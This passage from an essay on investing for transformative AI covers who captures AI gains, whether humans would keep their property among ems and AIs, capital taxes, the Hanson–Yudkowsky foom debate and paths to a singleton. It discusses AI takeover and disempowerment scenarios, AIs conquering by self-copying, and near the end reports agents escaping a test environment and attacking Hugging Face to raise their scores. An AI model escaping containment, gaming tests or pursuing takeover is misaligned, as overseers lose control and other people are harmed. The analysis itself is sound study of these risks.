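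Investors can't easily own this kind of scarcity. A singer's voice belongs to the singer, and if investors own the concert hall, robots could build another. If Imas is right, people in such jobs keep earning good wages, and capital earns less because people already have as many automated goods as they want.

Trammell, who joined Imas on the podcast, thinks it more likely that nearly all income will go to capital. He imagines somebody in medieval Mongolia predicting the effects of automation from the goods of the time. That person might have expected people to have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and to spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell adds that people who never tire of what machines can provide will save the most, and so will eventually own most of the wealth.

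Owning shares partly hedges a worker between the two forecasts. Capital does best in Trammell's future, where wages collapse, and worse in Imas's, where the worker may still have a decent job. Chen's model gives the same reason for holding shares, but the reason here doesn't depend on particular numbers.

AI developers could gain the most, but their scarcity is also the easiest to lose. A trained model costs little to copy, so high profits last only while rivals have nothing as good. *Investing for the Singularity* suggests that a lead of a few months could keep growing, because the best AI would help its owner improve it and secure resources. If that doesn't happen, competition will shift the gains to customers, with a share going to suppliers of computing power.

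Anthropic's shares are already priced for a lot of success. The company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, more than 21 times the annualised revenue of $81 billion reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). If it eventually keeps 30 per cent of revenue as profit and investors pay 20 times profit for the shares, revenue would have to reach about $290 billion just to support that first-day price. Anthropic has also committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, which its suppliers will receive whether or not its shareholders do well.

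Those suppliers include the chip makers. For decades, the number of computer chips grew enormously and their value fell almost as fast, but AI has interrupted this pattern. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nvidia's H100 AI chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips now exist, because smarter models make each hour of computing more useful.

How long these gains last depends on how quickly other firms can add capacity. *Investing for the Singularity* distinguishes chip designers from chip factory owners. It predicts that Nvidia, which designs chips and pays others to make them, will become worthless once AI can do the designing. That seems too strong, since Nvidia would keep its cash and its stakes in other firms, but its advantage in design could shrink. Chip factories take longer to copy than chip designs. They might become extremely valuable for a while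 and then lose most of that value when AI builds better ones, so their owners would have to sell before then. The same applies to power stations and to factories that could make robots.

Fuel and raw materials look safer, because robots can't create a copper deposit, but cheap labour can still reduce the profits of people who own one. Suppose a good mine produces a unit of copper for 80, and the worst mine still in business produces it for 100. The price is then 100, and the good mine makes a profit of 20. If machines cut all mining costs by nine-tenths, the price drops to 10 and the profit to 2. To bring the profit back to 20, the price would have to rise to 28, which means demand would have to grow until miners used deposits that would once have cost 280 per unit to mine. An economy that kept doubling might create that much demand, but mine owners could have some years of low profits first.

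Land is more likely to stay scarce, and millions of ordinary people already own some, but much of their property's value is in the building. In a house worth 300,000, for example, the land might account for 120,000 and the building for 180,000. If robots could build an identical house for a tenth of the current cost, the building would be worth only 18,000, and the land would have to rise to 282,000 for the owner to break even. Land near offices is expensive partly because people commute to them, so it could become cheaper if the jobs disappeared. Sites suited to power generation or data centres might gain value, as might places where newly rich people want to live.

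A broad index fund owns a little of nearly everything on this list except unlisted firms and most land, but it also owns companies that would lose value. *Investing for the Singularity* predicts that existing software will become almost worthless, but that a broad index would do reasonably well even if a private company won the AI race, because it would contain many of the physical assets that AI needs during the transition. The fund's main weakness comes up in Imas and Trammell's discussion of universal basic capital, a policy of giving every citizen a portfolio of shares. Anthropic might fail and an obscure robotics company might take over the economy, and the fund would own none of that company until it listed its shares.

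## Whether human owners would keep their property

Assets are useful to a human investor only while other people, ems and AIs respect the investor's claim to them. In an economy of competing powers, no singleton could cancel such claims. But ems or AIs would do nearly all the work, manage the firms and perhaps staff the courts, while humans owned much of the wealth and contributed almost nothing to production. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that humans would probably be allowed to keep their wealth.

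### Short people and tall people

Hanson compares the risk that ems would refuse to repay their loans and seize the rest of the capital with risks that people already live with. Today's children could refuse to repay their student loans or to fund their parents' state pensions, and short people could kill all the tall people tonight. Most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members coordinated, yet such revolts are rare. In Hanson's example, short people hold back because blond people might be the next victims, nobody can say where the killing would end, and some of their best friends are tall.

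Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. Hanson would therefore let ems live and work among humans, and borrow and lend through the same institutions. He thinks it would be unwise to banish them to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property. A footnote extends the argument to any AI that could want to revolt.

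Ems would be strongly tempted to default on their loans. In the earlier example of the copied lawyer, each copy earns 17,000, spends 5,000 on running costs and 10,000 on its loan, and has 2,000 left. If all the copies stopped repaying their loans, each would have 12,000, six times as much. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse any em whose copy had deliberately defaulted. This would deter a single family of copies from defaulting, but not all borrowers together. A general default would also stop lenders from financing new copies, which would protect the existing lawyers from competition. Hanson's case therefore depends heavily on ems fearing that their own property would be taken next.

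The fear that robbing one group will lead to robbing others is strongest when no clear line separates the groups. Height, for example, offers no obvious cutoff, but anybody can tell an em from a biological human, so ems could agree to rob only humans. Rich ems might still object, for fear that their own shares would be taken next. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, on Slate Star Codex, says Hanson hopes for this, and hopes that retired ems would be allies too. Suppose a year of computing at human speed costs an em $100 and it has saved $10. At 1 per cent interest, its savings would pay for it to run for ever at a thousandth of human speed, experiencing about one week every twenty years. Such an em would need stable property rights even more than a human pensioner does.

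Alexander jokes that somebody would probably bomb the data centre before this em had been retired for many minutes. Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book for Econlib in 2016, thinks Hanson's argument is much weaker than it looks.

### Law instead of shared values

Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether machines will share human values. *Prefer Law To Values* compares the situation to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care that the locals obey the law and respect property, whatever else the locals want. The comparison depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans. They could repeal a law that protected only humans without harming themselves, but abolishing property in general would severely disrupt their own dealings.

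In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that older generations can pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks enforcing such contracts is much easier and safer than the philosopher David Chalmers's preferred approach of proving that AIs, and all the systems they go on to create, will have benign values.

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* applies the same idea to AI. AIs that owned property would have something to lose from a revolt, and each would fear being robbed next if robbery became normal. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) connects this to retirement, since an AI that expects newer models to replace it will one day live on its savings, as humans would. The argument is weaker for an AI that expects never to become obsolete, one of the objections the interview discusses.

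Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion using game theory. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although both would lose heavily from the conflict. An AI that can own nothing has little to gain from peace. If it could hold property and make binding contracts, it would benefit from peaceful trade for as long as the peace lasted.

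### A thousand years in one

Ems would test these institutions for much longer than the calendar suggests. According to Slate Star Codex, Hanson expects the em era to last about one to two human years, which ems would experience as millennia. For ems running at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year parliamentary term would take about a day and a half of calendar time. If a human shareholder had to wait a week to see a lawyer, these ems would go through about 19 years of politics in the meantime.

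Suppose the economy doubles every month, as in *The Age of Em*. A human's investments then grow about 4,000-fold in a calendar year. Ems that run about 1,000 times faster than humans experience that calendar year as about 1,000 years, so for them the growth is only 0.8 per cent per em year. The table shows what happens if human owners also face a small, constant chance of losing everything in each em year.

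| Chance of losing everything, per em year | Chance of still owning anything after one calendar year | Average growth in wealth, counting the losers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,500-fold |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 27-fold |
| 1% | 0.004% | A loss of more than 80% |

In the middle row, the average looks tolerable only because about one owner in 150 would be extremely rich, while the rest would have nothing. A household that only wants to replace its wages has better odds. In the earlier example, its income from capital had to rise tenfold, which would take a little over three months, or 277 em years. Its chance of keeping its property that long is about three in four at the lowest risk and one in four at the middle one.

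Speed also weakens the friendships that Hanson counts on. A ten-second pause by a human in conversation feels like nearly three hours to a fast em. The first ems would remember human husbands and wives, but Hanson expects lenders to favour copies with unusual values. The typical em could therefore soon have little in common with the people it pays.

However, ems need not die of old age, so the judge and both parties in an em court might personally remember signing the contracts. A thousand years of human history spans some forty generations, most of whom never agreed to the contracts they inherited. Property is therefore safer over an em year than over a year of human history, though nobody knows by how much.

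### States that no longer need people

Humans could also lose control of their wealth without a revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need people to function. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of American spending, and workers receive most of the income. If AI does the work, firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, and no AI has to plan the result.

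States currently depend on citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who apply the law. Suppose an economy produces 100, workers earn 60 of it, and the state taxes all income at 30 per cent. Workers pay 18 of the 30 it collects. If output then grows tenfold and the workers' share falls to 6 per cent, they still pay 18, but the state now collects 300. A general strike would then cost the state 6 per cent of its revenue, down from 60 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to oil states, which can live off oil revenue and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

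If machines replace soldiers, the army may stop being a check on the government. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders, especially orders to act against their own people, but machines might not. AI surveillance could also stop protests before they begin.

Shareholders pay most of the tax in this example, but that doesn't make them safe. The state depends on the machines, which would produce just as much if it owned them. Today a government that seizes a factory often ruins it, because the managers and engineers leave and nobody invests there again. A government with AI managers, and robots that could build more robots, would have less to fear from seizing property.

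Competition between states gives owners some protection that they wouldn't have under a single dominant AI. Trammell and his co-author Dwarkesh Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, so the chips in a seized data centre would be worth only about a third as much after three years. The state would soon need to replace them, but other investors would be building in safer countries. This gives states a reason to respect investors' property, but they could still keep their promises to AI-run funds while breaking those to human pensioners.

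Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour became useless. People might keep some political power because they could still cause destruction, for example with biological weapons. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, states would have a reason to keep fewer humans at large. This reply is convincing about violence, but it doesn't rule out Trammell and Patel's other suggestion, that societies could deliberately preserve a wide distribution of power, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym.

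Oil states also differ widely. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Its public wealth fund, worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, holds over $300,000 for each resident. Norway's example supports the view that good institutions can outlast a state's need for taxes, but the Norwegian state still needs its citizens to staff its army and courts.

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that human owners might resemble kings who nominally owned everything but became figureheads. He thinks machines might continue to respect humans' property, since keeping people alive would be very cheap. The analyst Ben Thompson is more sceptical and finds it contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law stays stable, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*.

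### A leak of one per cent

Even if the law never changes, humans could end up owning only a tiny part of the economy. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge explains that to keep all the gains, owners would have to charge every AI the most it could pay for the use of their capital. They can't know that amount in a fast-changing economy, so some AIs would pay less, save the difference and invest it. Managers who understand a firm better than its shareholders do can also keep some of the gains.

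If human owners lose 1 per cent of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably keep less than half of the value in each round. Even if they kept half, their share would fall below 1 per cent after seven rounds.

A saver cares more about what their share of the economy is worth than about how large it is. Suppose the economy doubles in each round. Owners who keep 99 per cent of their share each time nearly double their wealth, and those who keep only half stay as rich as they were. They get poorer only if their share shrinks faster than the economy grows. Millidge, like Hanson, expects humans who invest well to become much richer while losing their influence.

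Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AIs outbid humans for land, energy and materials. Suppose a household lives on 50,000 a year from its shares and spends 15,000 of that on food, energy and housing. If its income triples to 150,000 but the cost of those necessities rises twentyfold to 300,000, it can no longer afford them, even though it still owns all its shares. It would have been better off owning some farmland and a power supply.

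A commenter on Millidge's post objected that owners would lose no wealth to AIs that faithfully worked for them, in which case the newcomers who gained would be other humans. Millidge therefore wants to prevent AIs that can trade and support themselves, while Assadi, Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own property so that they will defend it. Giving AIs property makes seizure of human property less likely but allows the AIs' share of the economy to grow. For someone who only needs an income, a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy is usually less dangerous than seizure.

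### Owners who outlived their power

Millidge's historical example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital before the industrial revolution but had become a minor economic force within 100 to 200 years. The economist Thomas Piketty has estimated that British farmland was worth about four years of national income around 1700 and roughly a tenth of one year's by 2010. Real national income grew more than a hundredfold over that period, so the land's real value perhaps doubled or tripled. An heir who kept the estate had not lost money, but the family no longer dominated the economy.

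Commenters disagreed about whether this was reassuring. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this considers only the families that survived. By one commenter's figures, eighteenth-century Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles in a population of 170 to 190 million, and many of their families later lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform.

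Some owners lost their wealth despite receiving legal compensation. Under American occupation after the Second World War, Japan's government bought most rented farmland from landlords and sold it cheaply to the tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 to about 10 per cent. The government paid in bonds, at prices fixed by reference to 1945. By 1949 the general price level had risen more than fiftyfold, so although most landlords were paid in full, the money bought very little.

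The end of slavery is an uncomfortable comparison, because investors in ems would also live off other minds' work. In 1833 Parliament, where slaveholders had plenty of influence, abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. It freed about 800,000 people and paid their owners £20 million, roughly 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, but gave the freed people nothing. In the United States, slaveholders had valued the nearly 4 million people they held at around $3 billion. They lost a war, and the Fourteenth Amendment voided all claims for compensation.

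In both countries, the law settled the claims according to who had power at the time. Human investors would be in the British slaveholders' position if they still had votes and allies in government when ems began to question their debts. If the investors were only figureheads by then, they would have to rely on the ems' interest in stable property rights.

### Taxes instead of seizure

Taxation is a milder danger to owners, and most people would gain from it. Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on capital, ideally a global one, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme after full automation. They report that in 2023 the richest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the public shares held by households, while the poorest half owned 1 per cent. If 100 households with this distribution received dividends of 100 in total, and the state took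 half of all dividends and shared the money equally, the richest household would receive 27.5 instead of 54, and the poorest 50 households together would receive 25.5 instead of 1.

| Households | Dividends each, without the tax | Income each, with the tax and payout |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 54 | 27.5 |
| Next 9 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Next 40 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Poorest 50 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Under the tax, the richest tenth lose and everybody else gains. Households in the next 40 per cent own some shares, yet the tax nearly quadruples their income from capital. They might do better by supporting such a tax than by buying a few more shares. The tax also makes buying more shares less attractive, because the buyer keeps only half of each extra dividend and needs the money less.

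The table would be the same if a public wealth fund acquired half of all shares without paying for them and gave everybody an equal dividend. If the fund bought the shares at market prices, existing owners would lose nothing at first, and the taxpayers who financed the purchase would gain only if the shares did well. A fund could also own foreign shares, so a firm could not escape it just by moving abroad. But a fund would leave citizens dependent on the state that ran it. Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because a government that hands out AI wealth gains economic power over its people.

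How much a tax costs an owner depends on growth. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility has 100,000 in shares and the state takes 10 per cent of all capital every year. With Hanson's return of 47 per cent, the shares are worth 3.3 million after ten years instead of 9 million. If the return is only 15 per cent, they are worth 135,000 instead of 367,000. Fast growth makes the tax bearable, but in a slower economy the same tax could remove most of the benefit of owning shares.

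Owners would try to escape such taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. The other country then has twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, or after a year at a 100 per cent return. Robots could also work in places with few people, or in space. Land can't move, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources provide no more than about 5 per cent of total income, which limits what the state can collect by taxing them.

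Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that a capital tax would hurt workers during the transition, while their wages still depended on having equipment to work with. In a simple economy where capital earns a third of income, equipment never wears out and savers insist on 5 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax on capital income would require investments to earn 10 per cent before tax. People would stop investing until capital was scarce enough to earn that much. Output and wages would be 29 per cent lower. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would be about 12 per cent worse off than without the tax.

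Once machines do all the work, people earn no wages that a tax on capital could reduce. The tax still slows growth, but it supports people who own nothing. A government that wanted to help them would therefore do best to tax capital lightly at first and heavily later, but investors who expected this would have less reason to build the machines.

Hanson has accepted taxes as a second-best solution since 1994, because they would leave more total wealth than a ban on ems. He would prefer people to diversify beforehand, and warns that politicians may fail to identify who has lost out. If each copy counts as a person, a tax on ems would also move money from the relatively poor to the relatively rich. That would make it the kind of special burden that he thinks might provoke a revolt. Taxing rich human shareholders would not have this problem.

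In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes that investors insure workers against losing their wages to machines. A bank splits a worldwide portfolio of shares, bonds and property into two claims. One pays out if machines take most jobs by a certain date, and the other pays out if they don't. The contract might define machines taking most jobs as a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years. Workers buy the first claim and investors buy the second. Hanson recommends worldwide assets because if a city or region plans to support its unemployed by taxing other locals, its whole tax base may collapse.

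He estimates that insuring a wage of $30,000 against a 1 per cent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, for a single payment of $30,000. To replace the wage permanently at a 5 per cent return, a worker would need $600,000, which would cost about $6,000 a year to insure. If capital earned 47 per cent after the machines arrived, about $64,000 would be enough, and insuring it would cost about $640 a year. Even the cheaper policy would work only if courts still enforced it once most of the people it protected were no longer useful.

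## What decides between the scenarios, and the signs so far

Insurance against losing one's wages is worth little if the winner of the race to build advanced AI can cancel every contract. Whether any project gains that much power depends mainly on how far it can pull ahead before the others catch up.

AI projects learn from one another, so it makes sense to measure a lead in time. Suppose one project is six months ahead, and its rivals reach each level of capability six months after it does. At any moment, the leader is more capable than they are by a factor of

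2^(lead / doubling time)

A leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead | Advantage from a one-month lead | Lead needed to be 1,000 times ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times | 1.06 times | 10 years |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.5 years |
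| Month | 64 times | 2 times | 10 months |
| Week | 67 million times | 20 times | 10 weeks |

If ten projects were racing and their capabilities could be added together, a leader 1.4 times as capable as each rival would have 14 per cent of the total, and one 64 times as capable would have 88 per cent. Nobody knows how large an advantage a project would need to overpower all the others, partly because capability has no agreed unit. But faster growth makes a lead of a given number of months more dangerous, including in Hanson's own scenario. If economies double every month, a country that starts six months late has an economy 1/64 the size of the leader's. Many powers can survive in that scenario only if new methods spread within weeks, or if those that fall behind can buy what they failed to invent.

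### The foom debate

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this for weeks in late 2008 on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains their posts. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself extremely quickly. A local foom, in which one project left the rest of the world behind, would probably produce a singleton.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools. UberTool sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people improve computers, yet he lost most of his funding in the early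 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes a programmer a little faster but leaves the programmer's brain as it was, whereas an AI could rewrite the program that does its thinking. *Hard Takeoff* compares this to the difference between setting aside the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. At 5 per cent, 100 grows to 350 in 50 years if the owner sets the interest aside, and to about 1,200 if the owner reinvests it. He expected self-improvement either to fizzle out, because each improvement led to a smaller one, or to accelerate sharply. Only a narrow range of returns would keep it at a pace that humans could follow.

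A commenter objected that compound interest works at any rate. Under the equation for the reinvested bond, dy/dt = my, capability doubles every year if m is 0.7 a year and every day if m is 250 a year. The analogy therefore doesn't show how fast an AI would improve. It also doesn't imply that relative leads would grow, since two bonds with the same interest rate keep the same ratio.

A project's lead grows if better AIs improve at a faster percentage rate. Suppose the growth rate is 10 per cent a year at a capability of 1, 20 per cent at 2, and so on. A project that starts at 1.1 reaches 110 after nine years, while a rival that started at 1 has reached only 10. The lead has grown from 10 per cent to elevenfold, and about a month later the formula makes it infinite. If better AIs instead improve at a slower percentage rate, because the easy discoveries have run out, the rival gradually closes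 the gap. Much of the debate was about which assumption is more realistic.

Yudkowsky offered some evidence for the first. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one human can. Evolution got from one to the other without deep redesign, so further improvements might bring similar gains. Computers are also much faster than brain cells. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week, and he thought that might be enough for an AI to go from below human ability to far above it. His argument didn't require such speed, though, and he said a two-year foom would be enough. Hanson answered that if outsiders noticed after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unprecedented.

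Hanson thought the main question was whether AI improves more through its architecture, meaning its basic design, or through its content, the many smaller things it has learned. If content matters more, developers can trade it and will tend to improve together. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a lone project's power would make it a million times stronger, but Hanson thought this was far from enough. To outweigh around ten billion people, an AI that started as the equal of one person would need about 33 doublings. In AI research, Hanson saw a few old ideas being recombined and no sign of such a run of discoveries.

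Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade content. Two AIs of different designs might both learn about apples, but each would store what it had learned in a form the other couldn't read. Hanson thought this was true of academic prototypes, whose designers have little reason to make them compatible, but much less true of commercial software.

Hanson also listed conditions that would keep competitors close together, such as leaks, shared standards and firms that need each other's products. Another condition, which matters directly to shareholders, is that competitors own large stakes in each other and so care less about who wins. Alphabet and Amazon are in roughly this position, since both develop AI and together they own about a fifth of Anthropic.

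A close race between AIs would not have reassured Yudkowsky, because the AIs could still all surpass humans and agree to exclude humans from the legal system. Hanson replied, as he does about ems, that the AIs would need that legal system themselves.

### How the arguments have aged

Hanson called it pure fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Large language models come close to this. Nearly all of them use versions of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and nobody had to enter facts into them by hand. But their training data is largely human writing, which fits Hanson's other claim that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans already know. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to need little data, but current models are trained on far more text than any person could read.

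Hanson has been mostly right about trade between AIs. Developers share a basic design, hire each other's researchers, and can train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also used R1's answers to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had built. This passed learned abilities between models from three companies, which Yudkowsky had thought unlikely. AI developers have also raised and committed enormous sums in public, rather than building AI unnoticed in a basement.

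None of this settles what will happen once AI does most AI research, which is the period that Yudkowsky's argument is about.

Hanson has become more confident. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he gives the full scenario, in which an AI outgrows everyone unnoticed and turns against its owners, a probability of much less than 1 per cent. It needs a technology that advances in one big jump, improves abilities of nearly every kind and stays secret within one project for a long time. Each of these is rare, and all three together would be much rarer if they were independent. If each had a probability of 10 per cent, for example, the combination would have a probability of 0.1 per cent. But a big jump might make the other two more likely. If it raised the probability of each of the others to 50 per cent, the combination would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. Hanson's scenario also requires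 the AI's goals to change radically, which a singleton run by loyal humans would not need.

Hanson's own forecast is still dramatic. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting, if past trends continue, a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that big, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance would be evidence against his view of AI, as would important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

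### Why Bostrom expects a singleton anyway

Most of Bostrom's reasons for thinking a singleton more likely than not don't depend on a foom. People have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and he extends that trend to a single unit. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could make a world order easier to enforce. Support might grow if people came to see a singleton as the only way to prevent arms races, especially after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. Whoever gained a decisive lead in AI or another powerful technology could also stop everyone else from catching up.

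The historical trend supports a singleton less strongly than it seems to. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mainly because empires broke up. Bostrom himself mentions that cryptography could make central control harder, and that people might resist a singleton if the drawbacks and risks of creating one outweighed the benefits. Most of his reasons for expecting a singleton would take effect too slowly to matter to today's savers, unlike a decisive lead in AI.

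### From many powers to one

One scenario can also follow the other. *Paths to singleton* assumes that a world of many powers can turn into a singleton, but that a singleton would have the motive and the means to prevent any rival from forming. If a world of many powers has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a singleton each year, it has about a 45 per cent chance of becoming one within 30 years.

Which scenario happens depends largely on whether AI projects sell their advances. A company that rents out its best model lets rivals use it, including to build their own models. But if self-improvement became more profitable than selling, the leader might stop serving customers and use all its AI to develop better AI. Its revenue could then fall while its power grew, and outside investors might mistake the drop for ordinary poor results when the company was starting to take over.

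Conquest may also become more attractive. Much of a conquered country's value lies in the skills of its people, who may flee, die or refuse to work. But an AI could copy itself onto captured computers and use them as well as their former owner did. The victims could threaten to wreck their own hardware, or could join together to punish aggressors.

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson warns of a less violent path, in which AI's productivity gains could concentrate power globally and undermine political institutions unless people strengthen those institutions' local foundations.

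Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition in an em economy like Hanson's would favour groups of em copies whose members willingly die for the group. Such a group could save an em at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and then delete it, which might multiply output several times. Ems that cared about their own survival would refuse to be deleted. Where wages barely cover the cost of running an em, even a modest advantage in productivity would let the loyal groups outbid everyone else for computers.

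Loyal groups would also be formidable in war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for ordinary people but little worse than everyday deletion for a group of loyal copies. If the survivors doubled every month, they would be back to their old numbers in just over three months.

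The groups could form a singleton peacefully too. Copies restored every day from the same saved state can't drift from their original loyalties, so a government could staff its army, police and civil service with them. Two governments that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides. After each inspection, they could restore the inspectors to their saved states, which would erase any secrets the inspectors had learned. If more and more governments joined, the inspection system could become a singleton.

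In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies of one em would find it easier to work together, but he expects organisations to get only somewhat larger. Both in nature and in human societies, loyalty is strong in small groups and weaker in large ones. Copies that learn different jobs grow apart, and resetting them all the time would throw away what they had learned. Property and contracts already provide most of the benefits of cooperation at a lower cost. An em could agree, before anyone created it, that its life would end when it could no longer pay its way. Hanson also rejects Yudkowsky's claim that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system, which he calls quite implausible in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*

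Hanson's objection about lost learning is strong for jobs that take months to master. It is weaker for soldiers and inspectors, the workers a singleton would most need, because their loyalty may matter more than their experience. So Hanson's world might not last even if ems come first. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes brain emulation as "not a stable resting point".

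Humans might also choose a single dominant AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, describes a view he finds surprisingly common in Silicon Valley, that humanity will or should voluntarily hand control to AI. In some versions, control goes to one or two systems. Parekh, an investor, would prefer billions of AIs working for eight billion people.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a two in three chance that the leading project tries for sole control, and a three in four chance that such an attempt ends with humanity dead or disempowered. If the project tries to share power instead, the chance of the same outcome is one in four. Overall, that makes 17 per cent for one nation in control, 25 per cent for several and 58 per cent for catastrophe. These figures are one person's guesses, and the labels differ from Bostrom's. For example, the paper counts as multipolar a scenario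 in which the nuclear powers jointly build a single superintelligence in one data centre, which Bostrom would call a singleton if it had no rival.

### A singleton that arrives after the boom

A late singleton can't take back dividends that owners have already spent. The share in the earlier example, whose yearly dividend jumps from 4 to 40 after 15 years, is worth 426 today if owners keep their claims for ever. It would be worth 80 if the machines never came. The table shows its value if a singleton later voids all claims, with the discount rate still at 5 per cent.

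| Length of the boom before the singleton | Value of the share today |
|---|---|
| No boom | 42 |
| 1 year | 60 |
| 2 years | 77 |
| 5 years | 125 |
| 10 years | 190 |

A boom of just over two years is enough to make up for losing every later dividend, but only for an owner who takes the dividends and uses them.

Reinvesting is much riskier. Suppose an owner starts with 100,000, earns Hanson's 47 per cent and spends only 2 per cent of their wealth a year to keep their fraction of the world's capital. Over ten years, they spend about 396,000 and end up with 9 million. A second owner, who spends the whole return, spends 470,000 and still has the original 100,000. If a singleton then cancels all claims, the second owner has done better, and the first has lost 9 million that they never used. The first owner's total spending overtakes the second's only after about ten and a half years.

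Shareholders' prospects also depend on how the singleton forms. Powers that merge by agreement can bargain over what each keeps. *Paths to singleton* suggests that an AI with 30 per cent of the combined resources might get the merged AI to spend up to 30 per cent on the original AI's goals. Human shareholders could benefit if their governments took part in such a bargain and still cared about them. A singleton that won by force would have less reason to honour old claims.

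### The race in late 2026

As of December 2026, no company is publicly known to be far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models near the frontier. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese and some months behind.

An earlier episode gives a rough idea of how long copying takes. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar results in mathematics and programming. A four-month lead makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

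Public models may understate the gap between AI companies, because companies don't release everything they have. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, OpenAI used an internal model to solve the Navier-Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. Outsiders can't easily tell how far such a model is ahead of rivals' unreleased models.

The same essay reports that Anthropic's models wrote 80 per cent of the company's new code in May 2026. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work is coding. If coding used to take 40 per cent of the time needed to develop a model, and AI now does four-fifths of it instantly, development takes 68 per cent as long as before, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast. If capability used to double every year, it would now double about every eight months, and a developer with a six-month lead would have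 models 1.7 times as capable as its rival's, instead of 1.4 times. The real effect could be larger, because models also help to plan and run experiments, or smaller, if researchers have to wait for computing power.

A recent incident has some bearing on Shulman's argument about copies. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and together attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI, to get better test scores. They cooperated without anyone having to persuade them, although agents that cheat on a test together are still far from a superorganism.

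### Jobs, wages and brains

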